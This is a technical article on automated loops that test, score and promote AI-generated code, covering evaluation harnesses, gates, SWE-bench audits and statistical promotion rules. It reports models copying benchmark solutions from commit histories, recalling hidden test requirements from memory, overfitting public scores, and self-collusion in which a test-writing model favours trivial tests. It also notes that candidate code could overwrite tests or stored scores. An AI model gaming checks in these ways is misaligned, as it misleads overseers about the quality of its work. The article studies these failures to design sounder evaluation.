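# Promoting AI-generated code through automated evaluation into later search, training and deployment

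## How a promotion loop works

A promotion loop is an automated process in which an AI system writes code, a second program tests and scores it, and whatever passes becomes material for the next round. Researchers have used such loops to search for mathematical constructions, speed up existing software and improve the coding agents themselves. The loops range from a few dozen attempts to millions, but they share the same parts.

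The *generator* is a large language model, usually with tools that let it read files and run commands. It writes a *candidate*, which is a piece of code, or a change to existing code, that has not yet passed any check. An *evaluation harness* runs the candidate, applies tests and returns scores. The *gate* is the rule that uses those scores to accept or reject the candidate. Some gates require a candidate to beat the *incumbent*, the version now in use, while others only require it to run without errors. *Promotion* puts an accepted candidate where later rounds, later models or users depend on it. In the next round, the generator works from a stock of code that includes its own earlier output.

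*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) defines one widely studied kind of loop, the "evolutionary coding agent". It has a task with an executable evaluator, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that write changes, and a search procedure that selects which programs to use in producing later generations.

### Two meanings of "harness"

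Current writing uses the word "harness" for two different things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation harness as the infrastructure that runs tests from end to end and grades the results, and an agent harness, or scaffold, as the system around a model that lets it act as an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) adds a narrower use, in which the harness is only the part of the agent that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* uses the word in its title for the agent's surroundings, but then advises developers not to build "a complex evaluation harness on day one".

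Below, "harness" always means the evaluation harness, and "scaffold" means the prompts, tools and control code that make a model an agent. In the 2026 literature, however, "harness evolution" normally means that an agent rewrites its scaffold. Under the definitions used here, the phrase could suggest that an agent rewrites its own tests, which would be far more alarming. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), for example, a model rewrites its "harness", meaning its scaffold, but cannot control the evaluation signals or the split between training and test tasks.

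### Two rounds with a file parser

Suppose a company owns a parser, a program that reads comma-separated files (the plain-text format in which spreadsheets exchange tables), and asks a coding agent to make it faster. The example and its numbers are invented. The original parser passes all 40 tests and takes 800 milliseconds to read a set of sample files. The loop looks like this:

```
incumbent = original_parser
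best_time = 800
archive   = [original_parser]
repeat:
    parent    = choose(archive)
    candidate = model.rewrite(parent, earlier_results)
    result    = harness.run(candidate, tests, sample_files)
    if result.all_tests_pass and result.time < best_time:   # the gate
        archive.add(candidate)                              # promotion
        incumbent, best_time = candidate, result.time
```

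The original parser reads one character at a time and keeps track of whether it is inside quotation marks, because a line break inside quotation marks is part of a field's text. A postal address, for example, may run over several lines. In round one the agent proposes a shortcut, which is to split the file at every line break and then handle each line separately. The new parser passes the 40 tests in 480 milliseconds, and the gate accepts it. But none of the tests contains a quoted field with a line break, and the new parser splits every such field in two.

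In round two the agent starts from the accepted parser. This parser treats each line as independent, so the agent spreads the lines over eight processor cores. The time drops to 130 milliseconds, all the tests pass, and the gate accepts this version too. The second improvement depends on the mistake in the first, because a parser can't safely process lines separately without knowing which line breaks are real.

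A later candidate might fix the fault by making an extra pass over the file to tell real line breaks from quoted ones, for a total running time of 200 milliseconds. It is correct and four times as fast as the original, but the gate still rejects it because it takes more than 130 milliseconds.

### When the output becomes an input

In ordinary software development, tests also miss bugs and programmers also build on buggy code, but a missed bug mostly damages the product. In a promotion loop, it also changes what the generator writes next, and the loop selects the code the generator sees using the same scores that failed to reveal the bug. A program can score highly because it is wrong, as the parser does, and a loop that favours high scorers will then pick it as a parent more often than correct alternatives.

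Feeding accepted code back gives these loops much of their power, so designers cannot simply leave it out. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares Google DeepMind's coding agent of that name with a version that gave the model the same initial program every time and never showed it earlier successes. On two mathematical tasks, matrix multiplication and sphere packing, the full system did clearly better for the same computing budget, averaged over three runs. The evidence is limited to these two tasks, but the comparison isolates the effect of feeding code back.

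The best program is often only a few steps removed from the first. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each. In the median run, the winning program was six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming problems. Most of the other iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. When a chain has only four steps, one mistaken acceptance makes up a large part of what the loop has produced.

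### False acceptance and false rejection

A *false acceptance* occurs when a candidate passes the gate even though it is wrong, harmful or no better than the incumbent. A *false rejection* occurs when a candidate fails even though it is correct and better than the incumbent. In the parser loop, a false acceptance causes a false rejection.

A gate can be right almost every time and still fill the archive with bad code. Let *q* be the share of candidates that are real improvements, *a* the share of the remaining candidates that the gate wrongly accepts, and *r* the share of real improvements that it wrongly rejects. Then the share of accepted code that should have failed is

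*a*(1 − *q*) / [*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*)*q*].

Suppose one candidate in a hundred is a real improvement, and the gate wrongly accepts 2% of the others and wrongly rejects 10% of the improvements. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 90 good ones and 198 bad ones. It classifies about 98% of the candidates correctly, but 69% of those it accepts are not real improvements. These figures are again invented, but in general, the rarer real improvements are, the stricter the gate has to be.

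Pelleriti and colleagues found real cases of the first kind of error. Some of their tasks came from programming contests that have a public score, which is available to the loop, and a private set of tests, which is not. They used the private tests to rescore the programs that had set new public records during the search. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems examined, meaning that their public gains did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of run and problem, so the rates are rough, but it shows that a program's score can rise while its quality falls.

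False rejections are harder to notice because nobody uses the rejected code, so nobody complains about it. Anthropic describes a clear case from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent completes at a computer's command line. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked in one particular place, so an agent that saved a working script elsewhere failed. In Anthropic's other example, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated flight booking and failed the test. Anthropic says the customer got a better solution, but this case is more debatable because the airline might well consider the rejection correct.

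A single false rejection usually does less harm than a false acceptance, because the loop loses only one idea and the generator may propose it again. But a faulty test blocks the same correct idea every time. Anthropic's rule of thumb for spotting such tests is that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than beyond the model's ability.

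### Four places an accepted candidate can go

The consequences of a false acceptance depend on where the code goes next. It can enter the *archive*, the store of evaluated programs from which the loop derives later candidates. It can become part of the agent's own scaffold, for example as a new editing tool. It can serve as training data for a model, either as an example to imitate or as a rewarded attempt. Or it can go into production, where people and other software run it.

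| Destination | What depends on the promoted code | How fast an error spreads | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Candidates that descend from it | From the next round, along the branches that use it as a parent | Easily, if the archive records parents: delete the entry and its descendants |
| Agent's scaffold | Everything the agent writes afterwards | From the next round, into all of the agent's work | The old scaffold is quick to restore; the code written in the meantime needs a separate check |
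| Training data | The next model and all code it writes | Not at all until training, then into every use of the model | With difficulty: deleting the example leaves the trained model unchanged |
| Production | Users, their data and connected software | As fast as the release reaches machines | The code is often quick to roll back; corrupted data or a leak may be permanent |

The faulty parser would do different damage in each place. In the archive, it would lead to more parsers that cut files at line breaks. As a tool in the agent's scaffold, it would garble the tables the agent reads, perhaps including the agent's own test results. As a training example, it could teach a model the shortcut, which would then turn up in programs unrelated to this company. In production, it would move half of a customer's address into the wrong row.

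The third row of the table has the largest difference in the work needed to fix a mistake. According to Hugging Face, if a mistake in the input to an agent's model happens while the model is in use, a developer changes the prompt and redeploys. A mistake during training shapes what the model learns, so the developer has to train it again.

One piece of code can reach several destinations. Google deployed AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing up large matrix multiplications in the software that trains its Gemini models. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's candidates, so an error in the rule could have reached the generator itself. Other systems combine destinations on purpose. TechTalks' *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook* (2026) reports on one that rewrites its scaffold and trains its model in the same loop, which means both channels need safeguards. Rewriting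 the scaffold alone brought an average gain of 14.5% across three benchmarks, and training the model alongside it added 4.7%.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest precursor of the promotion loop is *genetic programming*, which John Koza pioneered. It keeps a population of programs, scores each with a fitness measure, and makes new programs by altering single ones at random (mutation) or by swapping parts between two (crossover). The scored programs become parents, so the basic loop was already present. The weak point was how it generated new programs because, as Novikov and colleagues point out, people had to design the alteration rules by hand, and such rules can miss important properties of the problem. A language model trained on a large amount of code proposes more sensible changes.

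A second precursor is theoretical. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and the utility it should maximise. The searcher generates pairs of proposed rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a rewrite now yields higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so the proof also shows that waiting for one would not be better.

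Such a gate makes no false acceptances if the axioms are true, but it does make false rejections. Schmidhuber notes that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and that Gödel's theorems guarantee that any consistent system of sufficient strength leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited time and memory, the machine misses many more improvements. Nobody has built a full version of the machine.

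FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used a language model to generate programs and did not require proof that a new program was an improvement. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) paired a model whose weights stayed fixed with an evaluator. The evaluator discarded programs that ran too long, used too much memory or gave invalid output, and the rest went into a database with their scores. Each new prompt contained two programs from the database, chosen with a preference for high scorers, and the model wrote the next version. A run used on the order of a million samples from the model.

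FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three values per coordinate, with no three of the points on a line. The choice of problem helped because a short program can completely check a cap set, even though finding a large one is very hard, so the gate had almost no room for error. The parser's 40 tests can't check a parser completely, because they cover only a sample of the endless variety of possible files.

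Loops that change the agent itself have even weaker grounds for promoting a change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaced the proof with scores on coding benchmarks, because most changes cannot in practice be proven to help. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. They explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and that better coding ability makes the agent better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system in this line, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants).

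## Building the evaluation harness

Most software has no complete checker like the one for cap sets, so whoever sets up a loop for ordinary code has to pick a limited number of tests, decide their order, and turn the results into scores.

### Three stages, cheapest first

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the harness into three stages. In the first, *validation*, the harness checks the syntax and looks for structural security violations without running the candidate's main logic. If the candidate fails, the harness assigns it a flat penalty, such as −1e12, sets all its performance scores to zero, and skips the remaining stages.

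A valid candidate goes on to *verification*. The harness runs it in an isolated environment against unit and functional tests and records the number or share it passes. Failed tests add to the candidate's penalty. Only a candidate judged correct reaches the last stage, which measures performance, such as running time, memory use or how well calibrated the output is, depending on the loop's purpose.

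For the file parser, a harness of this kind might score four candidates as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| Candidate | Last stage reached | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a missing bracket | Validation | None run | −1,000,000,000,000 |
| Loses the last column of every row | Verification | 12 of 40 | −28 |
| Crashes on empty files | Verification | 38 of 40 | −2 |
| Splits the file at every line break | Performance | 40 of 40 | 1.67 |

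A parser loses one point for each test it fails. If it passes them all, its score is its speed-up over the original. The faulty parser from round one still scores highest, because no test contains a quoted line break.

After each run, the harness returns an overall score for AlphaEvolve to maximise, the separate scores and penalties used to calculate it, and any logs and error messages. The logs and messages go into later prompts, so the model can use information about why a candidate failed.

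The order of the stages saves machine time. FunSearch could only handle programs that took up to 20 minutes to evaluate on a single processor. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its models instead of millions, so it can use far more compute on each, and Novikov and colleagues put the feasible amount at about 100 compute-hours per candidate. Users can set up an *evaluation cascade*, a series of increasingly difficult test sets in which a candidate reaches the next set only after promising results on all the earlier ones. AlphaEvolve also runs new candidates at a small scale first to filter out faulty programs early.

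Suppose a loop produces 1,000 candidates and a full benchmark takes 100 hours per candidate. Benchmarking all of them would take 100,000 hours. If validation first removes 300 in almost no time, the total falls to 70,000 hours. If verification then takes an hour for each remaining candidate and passes 300, the total falls to 30,700 hours. Adding a five-hour reduced benchmark that passes 60 of those 300 brings the total down to 8,200 hours.

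A cascade can also discard good programs. A parser that spreads its work over eight cores needs time to start up, so it may be slower than the original on a small sample file, even if it is much faster on a large one. An early stage that compares speeds on the small file would discard it. It is safer to use the early stages to catch crashes and wrong answers, and to rank programs by speed only on inputs of the size that matters in use.

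### Choosing the scores

Google Cloud recommends that verification return a graded result instead of pass or fail, so that the search can favor candidates that are closer to passing. A parser that fails two tests then ranks above one that fails 28, whereas pass/fail results would rate them the same. The generator can repair the better parser over several rounds.

But the number of failed tests doesn't reliably show how much of a program is wrong. If someone added one test with a quoted line break, the round-one parser would pass 40 of 41 tests, yet fixing it would mean giving up the shortcut its whole design depends on. Graded scores are therefore most useful for choosing which programs to develop further, and code should pass every test before it goes to users.

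AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication combined graded scores with an exact check. Each candidate was a program that searched for ways to multiply matrices of a given size with fewer multiplications. The harness ran it from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it found and the share of starting points that reached it. That share distinguishes a reliable search program from one that succeeded once by chance. The harness also rounded every entry of the result to the nearest whole or half number, so that a close approximation couldn't count as an exact method.

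Loops often pursue several goals at once. Novikov and colleagues report that scoring several metrics often improves results even when only one of them matters. They suggest this may be because programs that excel on different metrics tend to have different structures, which makes the examples in the prompts more varied. The loop still has to combine the scores into a single ranking, and a weighted sum is risky when correctness is one of the terms. If each failed test costs one point and each doubling of speed earns two, a parser can offset two failed tests by doubling its speed. The scoring in the table prevents this by counting speed only after all the tests pass.

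Some qualities are hard to measure by running code, and Novikov and colleagues give simplicity as an example. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade such a quality in a separate call, then either include the grade among the other scores or use it to discard the candidate. A model can judge whether code is readable, which no unit test can do, but it may grade the same program differently on two occasions, and confident comments in the code may bias its grade. These weaknesses are a good reason to use model judges only for qualities that no executable check can measure.

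### Fixed tests and generated tests

Many harnesses use tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch* (a set of changes to the code). The harness then runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix. Some must go from failing to passing, and the others must keep passing. The developers wrote these tests to check one particular solution, so they may reject some correct patches and accept some wrong ones.

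In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a typical gap in test coverage. An issue in the plotting library seaborn called for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so one agent's patch passed even though it raised an error when only x had them. UTBoost has a language model write additional tests, runs them on both the developers' fix and the agent's patch, and flags any difference in results for human review.

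A model that writes a test has to predict the right answer, and it often gets it wrong. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, deal with this by running each generated test against a reference solution, which they take to be correct. A test consists of a function call and a predicted answer, and the check works like this:

1. Run the call on the reference solution, and discard the test if it causes an error.
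2. Discard the test if the same call already occurs in the suite.
3. Compare the predicted answer with the reference solution's answer. If they differ, keep the test but replace the prediction with the reference answer.

The corrections matter because even after training, the largest test-writing model, with seven billion parameters, reached only 36.8% test accuracy on a separate benchmark. A harness that used the model's predictions unchecked would often reject correct code.

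With the check in place, the generated tests did about as well as human-written ones. Wang and colleagues trained a small code model on each kind. Its average score across three coding benchmarks was 56.75% with the tests from Code-A1 and 56.23% with the human-written tests.

In Code-A1's main set-up, the test-writing model is given the candidate's code and can write tests that target its weak points. When Wang and colleagues hid the code, the code model trained on those tests scored lower, averaging 55.00% instead of 56.95%. In one case, a program meant to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero passed the human-written tests even though it mishandled duplicates. The test model eventually learned to generate lists with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

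In the parser loop, the original parser could serve as the reference. A script could produce thousands of random files, run both parsers on each and compare the resulting tables. The first file with a line break inside quotation marks would reveal the fault from round one. However, this method makes the reference's bugs part of the standard. If the original parser mishandles some rare character, a candidate that handles it correctly will fail. This method also doesn't work for a program that does something new, because there is no reference to compare it with.

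### Separating the candidate from its judge

In AlphaEvolve, the model rewrites only the code between markers in the source file. The `evaluate` function, which computes the scores, lies outside them. The markers restrict the model's edits but not what a program does while it runs, so a candidate program could still overwrite the test files or the stored scores. The harness should therefore run the candidate in a process without write access to either, and compare its output with the expected answers in a separate process that the candidate cannot reach.

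If the generator can read the tests, it can write code that produces the expected answers and nothing else. SWE-bench withholds its tests from the agent, but answers can leak in other ways. According to The Decoder, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

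A model can also remember answers from its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had vetted. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework used in the task. File permissions cannot prevent this kind of leak, so the tests have to be new or private.

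An error message from the harness, such as "expected 7 columns, found 8", helps the generator fix a bug but also gives away part of the test. After many rounds, the prompts may have contained most of the expected answers. A designer can limit this by returning detailed messages for some tests and only a score for the rest.

The model that proposes the code shouldn't grade it. If one model writes both the code and the tests, training can reward it for making the tests easy, which Wang and colleagues call self-collusion. When the model can see the code it is testing, training favors trivial tests, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. Self-play systems can prevent this by hiding the code while the model writes tests, but then the tests miss bugs specific to that code.

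Code-A1 uses two models instead. The code model gets more reward when its code passes tests, and the test model gets more when the code fails them. Half of the test model's reward depends on whether its tests are valid. When Wang and colleagues based the whole reward on validity, the test model converged on trivial tests. Training became unstable when they removed validity from the reward.

The evidence for using two models is modest. Code-A1 beat a single-model system at all three model sizes, but by only 0.3 percentage points at the largest. The single model could not see the code it was testing, so the comparison measures the benefit of targeted tests, not the harm from collusion. Both of Code-A1's models also start from the same base model and may share its blind spots.

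### Measuring the harness's own errors

Developers can measure how often a harness is wrong by running it on programs of known quality. The known-good set should contain several different correct solutions, because a harness may accept the original author's version and reject valid alternatives. The known-bad set can include old bugs, correct programs with a fault deliberately added, and trivial cases such as a parser that returns an empty table. The share of bad programs that pass estimates *a*, the false acceptance rate in the formula given earlier, and the share of good programs that fail estimates *r*, the false rejection rate.

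Showing that *a* is low enough takes many bad programs. To cut the share of bad code among the acceptances in the earlier example from 69% to 10%, *a* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. If none of *n* bad programs passes, the true rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A trial with 100 bad programs can therefore only rule out rates above 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000. Even then, the estimate holds only if the bad programs resemble the generator's actual mistakes, and it leaves out false acceptances caused by random variation in timings.

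*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by UTBoost's first author, uses a language model to produce many such programs. The model starts from the developers' fix for a SWE-bench task and writes variants that still pass the original tests. Three models then vote on whether each variant behaves like the fix. SWE-ABS runs the variants against an extended set of tests. If an equivalent variant fails, some test is too strict, and SWE-ABS loosens it. If a variant with different behaviour passes, the tests have a gap, and SWE-ABS adds a test to close it.

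Tests aimed at the faulty variants exposed more weaknesses than tests aimed at unexecuted code. Yu and colleagues first generated a batch of tests that caught at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Adding tests for lines the first batch did not execute raised the number only to 198, while tests aimed at the variants raised it to 251. Similarly, the 40 tests may well execute every line of the round-one parser, but its fault appears only with a particular kind of file.

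SWE-ABS also made some tests that were too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the results for all 500 tasks by hand and found that, for 53 of them, the new tests required details of the developers' fix that a correct patch doesn't need. They corrected these tests before reporting their main results. A loop that adds generated tests without this kind of review will probably reject some correct candidates.

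### What audits of SWE-bench found

The 30 highest-ranking agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified. The strengthened tests from SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%. Without the 53 tasks that needed correction, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total. For one Django task, 25 wrong patches had passed because the original tests tried only text as passwords, never numbers. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained logic errors, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

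A year earlier, the UTBoost audit found a different kind of fault, in the harness's own code. SWE-bench's harness reads test results from a text log, and it misread the log when the entry for one test ran over two lines. In one task, it recorded "Regression for #9362", part of a comment, as the name of a test. When Yu and colleagues repaired this code, the lists of required tests changed for 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 79 patches that had counted as passes turned out to be wrong. Together with the additional tests, the repair exposed 345 wrong patches across SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite.

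UTBoost found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified, far fewer than the 251 that SWE-ABS found. The 93 developers who vetted the benchmark had approved all of these tasks. The two projects examined patches from different agents, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that each audit misses some weak tests and that its count is a minimum.

OpenAI concentrated on the opposite error, tests that reject correct patches. In its audit of February 2026, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

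- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so correct patches without that function failed immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single issue, but the developers had fixed three at once and written tests for all of them.
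- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

Since OpenAI chose tasks that o3 tended to fail, the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its advice that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the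 agent-based review. A team that relies on models to check its tests may therefore miss flaws that let bad code through.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The tests may have been weak, or the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out. In a loop that promotes agents by benchmark score, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, these tasks would favour agents that write shallow patches or reproduce familiar function names, and those agents would then write the next version.

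### Defects that no check looks for

The parser's harness checks only the output and the running time, so a candidate that used ten times as much memory, or that no programmer could maintain, would pass without any deduction. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) reports a small real case of this kind. It involves a prompt rather than program code, but prompts are part of an agent's scaffold and go through a similar loop.

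Dingler used an automatic optimiser to improve an instruction for rating the severity of customer support tickets. One language model both followed the instruction and rewrote it. The harness compared the model's ratings of eight tickets with the correct ratings under rules written by a person. The model rated six tickets correctly with the original instruction, seven with one rewrite, and six with a later one, so the optimiser kept the version that scored seven.

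In that version, the model had mixed its own deliberations into the text, and one of the guidelines broke off in the middle. Both defects carried over into every later use of the instruction because the harness scored only the ticket ratings, not the instruction itself. We can't tell from a single run with eight tickets how often this happens, but the fix takes little work. Dingler recommends checking the format of whatever a model writes for the loop's own use, just as one would check output for users. For code, a harness can also limit memory use and the size of a change, and scan for known security flaws.

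Each of these checks works only if somebody thought of the defect beforehand. Dingler argues that the loop must not write its own specification, because it would then optimise toward its own blind spots. In his experiment, no version of the instruction produced the right rating for the eighth ticket, which fell on the boundary between two severity levels. Only clearer rules or more examples could have settled the rating, and Dingler says these must come from outside the loop.

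## Deciding whether a score justifies promotion

Some bad candidates will pass even a carefully built harness, so the gate needs a rule for how much weight to give a good score. A gain that would be convincing for a single candidate is much weaker evidence when the loop has picked that candidate from hundreds or has already used the same tests many times.

### How many acceptances are wrong

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 candidates, and 50 of them are real improvements. The gate accepts 90% of the good candidates and 2% of the bad ones. It therefore accepts 45 good candidates and 19 bad ones, so about 30% of the candidates it accepts are bad.

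The first section's formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, gives the same share, but odds are easier to work with. With *r* and *a* again standing for the rates of false rejection and false acceptance:

odds of good to bad among accepted candidates = odds among all candidates × (1 − *r*)/*a*

Here the odds that a candidate is good start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The gate multiplies them by 0.90/0.02 = 45, which gives 45 to 19, so about 30% of the candidates that pass are bad. In the earlier example, where only one candidate in a hundred was good, that share was 69%.

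The share of candidates that are real improvements can fall as a loop runs, because a good incumbent is harder to improve. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions. On a question-classification task, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the incumbent, depending on the model and task. With the error rates above, about 3% of acceptances would be wrong if 39% of rewrites were better than the incumbent, and about 35% would be wrong if only 4% were.

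A second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 45 again, provided its mistakes are independent of the first check's. It would then pass about 40 of the 45 good candidates and, on average, 0.4 of the 19 bad ones, so only about 1% of the final acceptances would be wrong. If the second check errs on exactly the same candidates as the first, it passes all 64. If it passes about 40 good candidates but also half of the 19 bad ones, about 19% of the acceptances are still wrong.

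A second test suite from the same model would probably also leave out quoted line breaks, so the faulty file parser would pass again. Comparing it with the original parser on random files is a better second check, because that doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right test.

### Why the best score is too high

A score is partly luck. The candidate may happen to suit the tasks in the benchmark, or the machine may be less busy when the candidate is timed. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a loop tests 100 candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent. On average, the highest scorer will appear about 2.5 points better than the incumbent. With four candidates the apparent gain is about 1 point, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2 points. Statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*.

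If the candidates really do differ, some of the winner's lead is real. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, *e* that of the noise in each score, and *κ* the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (about 2.5 for 100). In the model that Hu and Tang use, the winner's score on a fresh test set overstates its quality by an average of

*κe*² / √(*s*² + *e*²).

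If the candidates don't really differ, this is *κe*, the 2.5 points of the example. If *s* and *e* are both one point, the winner of 100 appears 3.5 points better than the average candidate but is really 1.8 points better. The model also includes an error that all candidates share, which can arise, for example, when the incumbent had an unlucky score. Such an error doesn't change which candidate wins, but it can lift a whole batch over the gate's threshold.

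Even a single candidate's score is biased once the gate has accepted it. If a candidate is one point worse than the incumbent, again with one point of noise, a gate that accepts any measured gain will pass it 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages half a point.

The remedy is to test the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, so in the example with 100 equal candidates, the expected gain in the retest is zero. The retest takes little compute because only the winner and the incumbent have to run. For the parser's speed, a new set of timings is enough. A coding agent needs new tasks, because repeating the old ones averages out the randomness in its answers but doesn't remove the advantage it may have had from the tasks that happened to be chosen.

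### How precise a benchmark score is

If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Reducing the standard error to one point at the same score would take 1,600 tasks.

Testing the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Suppose they differ on 10 of 100 tasks, with the candidate winning seven and losing three. The gain is 4 points with a standard error of about 3.1, compared with 5.7 if the two agents had faced different tasks. The result is still weak evidence, because a fair coin would come up heads at least seven times in ten tosses 17% of the time.

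A gate can also keep adding tasks until the evidence is strong enough. *PACE* (2026) describes one that works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, on each task where the candidate and the incumbent get different results, bets half its money on the candidate at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. With the error limit set at 5%, the gate accepts the candidate once the money reaches 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed series. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%.

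That limit applies to each candidate separately, so 1,000 useless candidates could produce 50 false acceptances. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee no longer holds if the loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the same tasks from round to round.

### What stricter gates cost

Hu and Tang tested whether every gate in a loop should be strict, fixing their hypotheses in advance. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction. The loop scored them on a set of 16, 64 or 256 questions that stayed the same for the whole run. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

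When loops accepted any measured gain, small question sets made progress look far greater than it was. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the true accuracy with 16 questions, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256. In another test, a newer model started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, the measured gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on unused questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other.

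But the stricter gates didn't produce better instructions. On question classification with 16 questions, the final instructions selected by a conventional significance test scored 7.4 points lower than the simple rule's for one model and 12.3 points lower for another, because the test rejected too many real improvements. Those from a gate that chose the winner on one half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half scored 1.6 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

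Reusing the questions may already make the simple rule stricter than it looks. If luck made the incumbent's score three points too high, a candidate with an accurate score has to be more than three points better to win. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and present it as a possible but unproven mechanism. Scoring the incumbent again on new questions removes the effect of that luck, but in the one setting where they tried new questions every round, the final result was no better.

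An audit at the end of the run did help. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, using about a tenth of the resources that the search took. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still too large to confirm a small gain.

All of these experiments used instructions, not code. They still give a reason to be lenient about what enters an archive, where a mistake only wastes some search, and to require a separate confirmation before a candidate enters the agent's scaffold, the training data or production.

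### How a test set wears out

The loop uses the tests in its *steering set* to decide which candidates to keep, and those in its *held-out set* only to measure the result. Once it uses held-out scores to choose a candidate, those tests become part of the steering set.

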